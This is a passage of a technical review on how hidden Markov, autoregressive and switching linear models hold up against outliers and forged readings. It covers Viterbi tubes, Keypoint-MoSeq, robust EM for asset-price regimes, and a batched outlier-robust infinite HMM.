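The Viterbi path alone does not show how probable the other paths are. Nicosia (2026), in *Tropical Viterbi Tubes for Decoding Uncertainty in Hidden Markov Models*, reports the set of all paths whose log-probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Each path in this "tube" is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times as probable as the Viterbi path. For a given state at a given time, one forward and one backward Viterbi pass give the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which some path through that state enters the tube. This takes about as much computation as Viterbi decoding itself. For the valve reports open, open, shut, open, the best path with the valve shut at time 3 also has it shut at time 4. That path is one-ninth as probable as the Viterbi path, so this smallest $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

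In simulations of 100 steps, the average margin was larger when decoding was more accurate. It was 8.8 when the states were easy to tell apart (98.7% accuracy), 3.0 when there were near-ties (75%), and 1.9 when the model had the wrong noise distribution (62%). Nicosia also decoded the movements of fish-eating bats and compared the result with recordings of their feeding sounds. The enrichment factor for these sounds was 2.25 where every path in the tube had the bat foraging and 0.27 where every path had it commuting.

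The margin is computed as if the readings were genuine, so it does not measure how many forgeries the path can withstand. In the three-state model with its correct readings, state 2 at time 3 has a margin of 43 to 1, yet altering one symbol changes the decoded state to 1. At the end of a long run of "open" reports, the valve's last state has a smaller margin, 36 to 1, but one forgery cannot change it. The path's resistance to forgery depends on how much of the margin comes from a few readings.

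Nicosia proves that if a disturbance changes the log-probability of every path by at most $r$, the new Viterbi path lies in the old tube of width $2r$. One forged symbol changes the difference in log-probability between two paths by at most $D$, so $k$ forgeries cannot change a state whose margin exceeds $kD$. This bound is often too cautious. In the middle of the valve's long run, the margin is 324 to 1, so the bound guarantees that two forgeries cannot change the state, but changing it takes four.

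For decoding, an exact count is possible with any number of states, because a path loses its place as soon as one rival beats it. Let $\hat x$ be the decoded path, and let $V_t(i,j)$ be the largest lead in log-probability over $\hat x$ that a rival ending in state $i$ can have at time $t$ when at most $j$ readings are forged. With

$$c_t(i,j) = \max_h\bigl[V_{t-1}(h,j) + \ln a_{hi}\bigr] - \ln a_{\hat x_{t-1}\hat x_t},$$

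the recursion is

$$V_t(i,j) = \max\Bigl\{c_t(i,j) + \ln\frac{b_i(y_t)}{b_{\hat x_t}(y_t)},\;\; c_t(i,j-1) + \max_l \ln\frac{b_i(l)}{b_{\hat x_t}(l)}\Bigr\}.$$

Forging $k$ observations cannot change the decoded path if no $V_T(i,k)$ is positive. Checking this takes as much computation as $k+1$ Viterbi passes, plus a search for the best false symbol for each pair of states. In the valve example, no single forgery can change the all-open path, but two at either end of the run can.

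## Autoregressive hidden Markov models and switching linear models

In an autoregressive model with $p$ lags, a false reading enters up to $p+1$ emission terms, and it often does much more harm as a lag than as an outcome.

### A bad lag

Suppose two regimes have unit noise and one lag each, with a coefficient of 0.9 in the first regime and 0 in the second. The true values are near 0, and one reading arrives as 100. That reading gives almost no evidence about the regime, because after a reading of 0 both regimes predict 0 and make 100 equally improbable. The next reading is near 0 again, as the second regime predicts, but the first regime predicts 90 because of the bad reading. The log-odds against the first regime are then $90^2/2 = 4050$.

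Heavy-tailed noise reduces this figure without making it harmless. With Student-t noise and 4 degrees of freedom, the odds against the first regime are

$$\Bigl(1+\frac{90^2}{4}\Bigr)^{5/2},$$

or about 185 million to 1. The same noise model copes well with the false value as an outcome. If the reading before the 100 had been 1, the first regime would have predicted 0.9, and a Gaussian model would have counted the 100 as evidence for that regime with log-odds of 90. Under Student-t noise the odds change by only 5%. A false outcome is almost equally far from every prediction, and heavy tails make the small difference irrelevant. A false lag moves the predictions themselves apart, so one regime misses by 90 and the other by nothing.

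The transition step moves the filter's probability back toward the first regime, but slowly if the readings stay near 0, because both regimes then predict nearly the same value. If each regime persists with probability 0.9, the probability of the first regime climbs from almost zero to only about a third after five steps. Decoding inserts a false one-step visit to the second regime whenever the evidence from the bad lag outweighs the penalty for switching there and back. The table shows the smallest lag error that causes such a visit during a long stay in the first regime, when the neighboring readings are 0.

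| Probability of staying in a regime | Gaussian noise | Student-t noise, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| 0.999 | 5.8 | 35.1 |

Making the regimes more persistent helps against moderate errors, especially with heavy tails. To withstand a lagged value of 100, a Student-t model would need a persistence of about 0.99993, and it would then also miss most genuine short visits. With several lags, the false visit can last several steps, and the evidence for it adds up at each step, while the switching penalty applies only once in each direction.

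### Missing readings and a hidden signal

A missing reading is also harder to handle here than in a hidden Markov model, where the algorithm just skips that reading's emission term. Suppose the last reading was 2 and the next one is lost. The reading after that has mean 1.62 and variance 1.81 if the first regime held at both steps, and mean 0 if the second regime held at either. Its emission term therefore depends on two successive regimes. After a gap of $k$ readings, the term depends on $k+1$ regimes, so with $S$ possible regimes the algorithm must consider $S^{k+1}$ regime sequences. The usual calculation applies again once $p$ consecutive readings have arrived.

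That works for short, visible gaps. If any reading might be wrong, the true signal has to be a hidden variable at every step:

$$x_t = W_{z_t}x_{t-1} + \mu_{z_t} + w_t, \qquad y_t = Hx_t + v_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the regime. This is a switching linear model, also called a switching linear dynamical system. The autoregression now runs through the hidden signal $x_t$, and a false reading enters a single emission term. In the example above, with the first regime active and Student-t noise in the sensor as well, a reading of 100 shifts the estimated signal by about 0.07. The next prediction is then off by 0.06 instead of 90.

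The computation needed for exact filtering in a switching linear model grows exponentially with the number of readings. A Kalman filter gives the exact posterior for any one sequence of regimes, but $S$ regimes and $t$ readings give $S^t$ sequences, and the full posterior is a mixture with one Gaussian for each. With 50 regimes, five readings already give 312 million components.

Practical methods approximate the mixture in one of three ways. A mixture Kalman filter keeps a limited number of regime sequences, each with its own Kalman filter, and drops the rest. If a false reading makes the right sequence look improbable and the filter drops it, later readings cannot bring it back. Other filters merge components into one Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. If the signal is equally likely to be near 0 or near 100, the merged mean is 50, which is far from both likely values. Gibbs sampling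 works on a whole recording and alternates between drawing the regimes given the signal and drawing the signal given the regimes. Both steps are easy, since the first uses an autoregressive hidden Markov model and the second a linear Gaussian model. The draws converge to the exact posterior only in the long run, so a finite run gives an approximation.

A limit on how far one reading can move the exact posterior does not apply to any of these approximations, because each adds its own error, which a bad reading can increase.

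### Parsing animal behaviour

Neuroscientists use autoregressive hidden Markov models to divide an animal's movement into short actions such as rears, turns and pauses. The program MoSeq does this from depth video, with one regime per action. Ordinary video is easier to record, and neural networks can mark body parts, called keypoints, in each frame. But when Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues fitted the same model to eight keypoints on mice (*Keypoint-MoSeq*, 2024), it switched rapidly between implausibly brief actions.

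They traced the flicker to jitter in the keypoints. Two cameras tracking the same body part agreed on its overall path, but the fast fluctuations around that path were unrelated, so they could not be real movement. The fluctuations were about as large as the disagreement between people labelling the same frame. The false switches clustered at times when the keypoints jittered and when the tracking network's confidence was low. Some errors also spread within a frame before the data reached the model, because the software rotates each frame so that the line from tail to nose always points the same way, and a misplaced tail therefore shifts every other keypoint.

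Smoothing the data first did not solve the problem. A low-pass filter removed the jitter, but it also blurred the real transitions, and median and Gaussian smoothing brought no improvement. Weinreb and colleagues instead rebuilt the program as a switching linear model. The hidden signal is the animal's pose in a few dimensions, and the animal's position and heading are hidden as well, so the model can correct a bad alignment. The keypoints have Student-t noise, with a separate noise scale for every keypoint in every frame. The prior for that scale depends on the tracking network's confidence $c$:

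$$s_0 = 1 + \frac{100}{1+e^{20(c-0.4)}}.$$

A detection has a scale close to 1 when its confidence is high, 13 when its confidence is 0.5, and about 100 when its confidence is near 0. A low reported confidence therefore works like a soft version of declaring the reading missing.

In 20 fits of each model, the new model's transitions coincided more often than the old model's with sudden changes of pose and with the transitions that MoSeq found in simultaneous depth video, and less often with low-confidence detections. The new model also did better on filtered keypoints and on keypoints from a tracker trained to avoid jitter. When Weinreb and colleagues erased between one and eight keypoints for up to three seconds in every ten, the new model preserved the actions and their boundaries better than the old one.

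The lengths of the actions are weaker evidence, because both models have a "stickiness" parameter that raises the probability of staying in a regime, and Weinreb and colleagues adjusted it to give a median duration of 400 milliseconds. Users do the same. *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice* describes choosing the value by trial until the median reached 10 frames, or roughly 400 milliseconds. The agreement with depth video is more convincing, because errors in the keypoints do not affect the depth video.

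The program also lacks a theoretical guarantee. Different random seeds give slightly different segmentations, and Weinreb and colleagues say that a proper estimate of the posterior is impractical with their procedure. They suggest fitting the model many times and using a score they devised to pick a consensus fit. Laboratories still use the program, often with more lags than in the two-regime example above. *Learning When Visual Context Matters for Mouse Behavior Analysis* (2026) fits the model with three lags and masks low-confidence keypoints.

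### Regimes in asset prices

In financial data, one corrupted price can affect two observations even when the model has no lags. Erlwein and Ruckdeschel (2013), in *Robustification of Elliott's on-line EM algorithm for HMMs*, model the logarithmic return of an asset, $\ln(S_{t+1}/S_t)$ for prices $S_t$, as Gaussian with a mean and volatility that depend on a hidden regime. Each price enters two returns, so if the price stays at 100 but is once recorded as 110, the model receives a return of +9.5% followed by one of −9.5%.

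The algorithm filters the data in batches of ten to fifty returns and re-estimates the means, volatilities and transition probabilities at the end of each batch. The two false returns cancel in the estimated mean, but both increase the estimated variance. In a batch of 20 returns from a regime with a volatility of 1%, they raise the estimated volatility to about 3%, which the algorithm carries into the next batch.

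Erlwein and Ruckdeschel argue that such values should not be modelled as a regime. A high-volatility period recurs and helps prediction, but an outlier is a rare event with an unknown distribution and may never recur in the same form. They are less concerned about outliers in the chain itself, because it has only finitely many states to jump to. They make the algorithm robust one step at a time, starting with the likelihood weight of each return in each regime and going on to the parameter estimates. The new algorithm is no longer fully recursive, so it loses part of the speed that made the original attractive.

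### Outliers that create regimes

A model that can add regimes gives an outlier one more way to do harm. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* uses the emission model

$$y_t = f(u_t)\,\theta_{z_t} + e_t,$$

where $u_t$ is a known input, $\theta_i$ holds the unknown coefficients of regime $i$, and the noise $e_t$ is Gaussian with known covariance. If the inputs include earlier readings, this is an autoregressive hidden Markov model. The probability of moving from one regime to another grows with the number of times the model has already made that move, and a small share always remains for a regime it has never used.

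The weighted update of Duran-Martin and colleagues protects the coefficients of each existing regime but, by the paper's first theorem, not the choice of regime. The coefficients of an established regime are well estimated, so its predictive distribution is narrow, whereas an unused regime has only its prior and a wide predictive distribution. A wide Gaussian gives a sufficiently distant value a higher density than a narrow one does.

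Suppose the noise variance is 1, the input is 1, and both regimes predict a mean of 0. An established regime whose coefficient has variance 0.01 has a predictive variance of 1.01, and an unused regime with prior variance 1 has a predictive variance of 2. A reading of 100 favours the new regime by log-odds of 2,450. If the prior probability of a new regime is one in a thousand, a reading of about 5.4 is enough to make it more probable than the established one. The new regime has no past readings to compare the outlier with, so the algorithm applies the ordinary update at full weight, which moves the estimated mean of its coefficient to 50.

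As the outlier grows, the probability of every existing regime goes to zero. Given the correct observation, they would all have positive probability, so the posterior influence function is unbounded.

Student-t predictions do not prevent this. When the model learns a regime's noise variance as well as its mean, the regime's predictive distribution is a Student-t whose degrees of freedom increase with every reading. The paper compares a new regime with 5 degrees of freedom and an old one with 1,000. For a very large reading $y$, the odds in favour of the new regime grow like $|y|^{995}$.

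### Weights and batches

The repair changes how the algorithm chooses regimes. It divides the readings into batches of $B$ and allows a change of regime only at the start of a batch. The score of regime $i$ for the batch is

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} W_{i,t+b}^2 \,\ln P(y_{t+b}\mid z=i) \;+\; \ln P(z=i\mid \text{past}),$$

with the same kind of weight as in the coefficient updates, such as the inverse multiquadric. A reading far from a regime's prediction now counts for little, and an isolated outlier shares its batch with correct readings that point to the right regime.

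With the scale $c=2$, the reading of 100 in the example above raises the odds of a new regime by a factor of about 2.7. In the bad-lag example from the start of this section, the weights also reduce the odds against the first regime from $e^{4050}$ to about 3 to 1, if the coefficients are known. The same limit applies to correct readings, so no single reading can shift the odds between those regimes by more than a factor of about 3, and a real change takes longer to establish.

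Batching saves computation because the algorithm chooses one regime per batch instead of considering every sequence of regimes within the batch. It approximates the posterior with particles, each carrying one history of regimes, and discards old, rarely used regimes when the number of regimes reaches a cap. Batching also introduces a delay, and if the regime changes in the middle of a batch, the algorithm still assigns the whole batch to one regime.

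The paper's second theorem combines its bounds for the regimes and the coefficients to show that any batch of false outcomes has a finite influence on the two jointly. It requires $W$ and $W^2\|y\|^2$ to be bounded. The second condition is stricter than the one for a single Kalman update, which involves $\|y\|$ without the square. An appendix claims that the weights implied by Huber's loss also qualify, but for those weights $W^2$ shrinks only in proportion to $1/\|y\|$. $W^2\|y\|^2$ therefore grows without limit, and so does the evidence an outlier gives for a new regime.

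The proof of the paper's bound on the regimes does not depend on batching, although the paper credits batching with the bound. The proof bounds each reading's contribution through its weight and then adds up the $B$ contributions, which works equally well for $B=1$. Without weights, one large enough outlier would still dominate a batch of any size. Batching helps in practice because clean neighbours can offset an outlier whose effect is bounded but still large enough to matter.

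The guarantee does not cover false lags in autoregressive models, because it allows false outcomes but assumes that the inputs are correct, and a lag is an input. The bounds in the proof depend on the size of the inputs, so they rise as a false lag grows. Suppose the second regime in the earlier example has an estimated coefficient of 0 with standard deviation 0.1, and a false lag of 100 precedes a correct reading of 0. The regime predicts 0, so the residual is zero and weighting by the residual gives the reading full weight. The estimate stays at 0, but its standard deviation falls to 0.01, as if the algorithm had seen 10,000 ordinary readings with lags of size 1. The influence of the false lag is 48 by the paper's measure, and it grows with the square of the lag.

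### Tests of the batched method

The paper compares the full method with a version that weights only the coefficient updates, and with the ordinary online model. The table gives the root-mean-square error of one-step forecasts. The last column is for an offline sampler fitted to all the data.

| Data | Batch size | Full method | Weighted coefficients only | Ordinary | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
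| Simulated regression | 2 | 46.1 | 103.8 | 101.7 | 2.9 |
| Electricity demand | 6 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Order flow | 1 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.552 |

The simulated data have 2,500 readings, three regimes and 100 coefficients per regime. One reading in a hundred is a random value between −600 and 600. The full method found the right number of regimes, while each of the other two online versions created more than 30 false ones. Weighting only the coefficients gave no advantage, as the first theorem suggests. If the score includes the outliers, the error of 46.1 is better than it looks, because the outliers alone give any forecaster that cannot predict them an error of about 35. The offline sampler avoids this minimum error because it is fitted to data that include the outliers and keeps extra regimes for them.

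The full method assigned 99.6% of readings to the right regime by the paper's recall measure, compared with 36% for the ordinary model, and detected changes 3.4 readings late on average. Longer batches can cause much longer delays. On 4,050 measurements from a borehole, where outliers come in bursts, tuning gave a batch length of 21. The full method's recall was 58%, against 50% for the ordinary model, but its average delay was 78 readings instead of 19. These figures are measured against the regime changes found by the offline sampler, which are doubtful because that sampler also followed the outliers.

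On almost 32,000 hourly values of electricity demand, the full method switched to a different regime from March 2020, when the pandemic altered consumption. The other two versions stayed mostly in one regime.

Only the order-flow test is autoregressive. Each of its 8,273 readings is the net volume of Microsoft shares bought and sold over 400 trades. The tuned batch size was 1, and the three online versions differed by far less than the variation between runs. The test could hardly have exposed the problem of corrupted lagged readings. Its model gives every regime the same lag coefficient, about 0.11 for the full method, so an error in the lagged reading shifts every regime's prediction by the same small fraction of that error.

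These experiments also do not involve an adversary. The theorem allows arbitrary values within one batch but assumes that earlier data are clean. An adversary who consistently forges many readings in a row can make the model learn a regime that does not exist. The excess-risk bound of Chen and colleagues covers corruption throughout a long sequence, but it assumes a single, known transition matrix. In a switching model, the algorithm has to infer which matrix applies at each step from the same corrupted readings, and an adversary can choose false values that make the wrong matrix fit.
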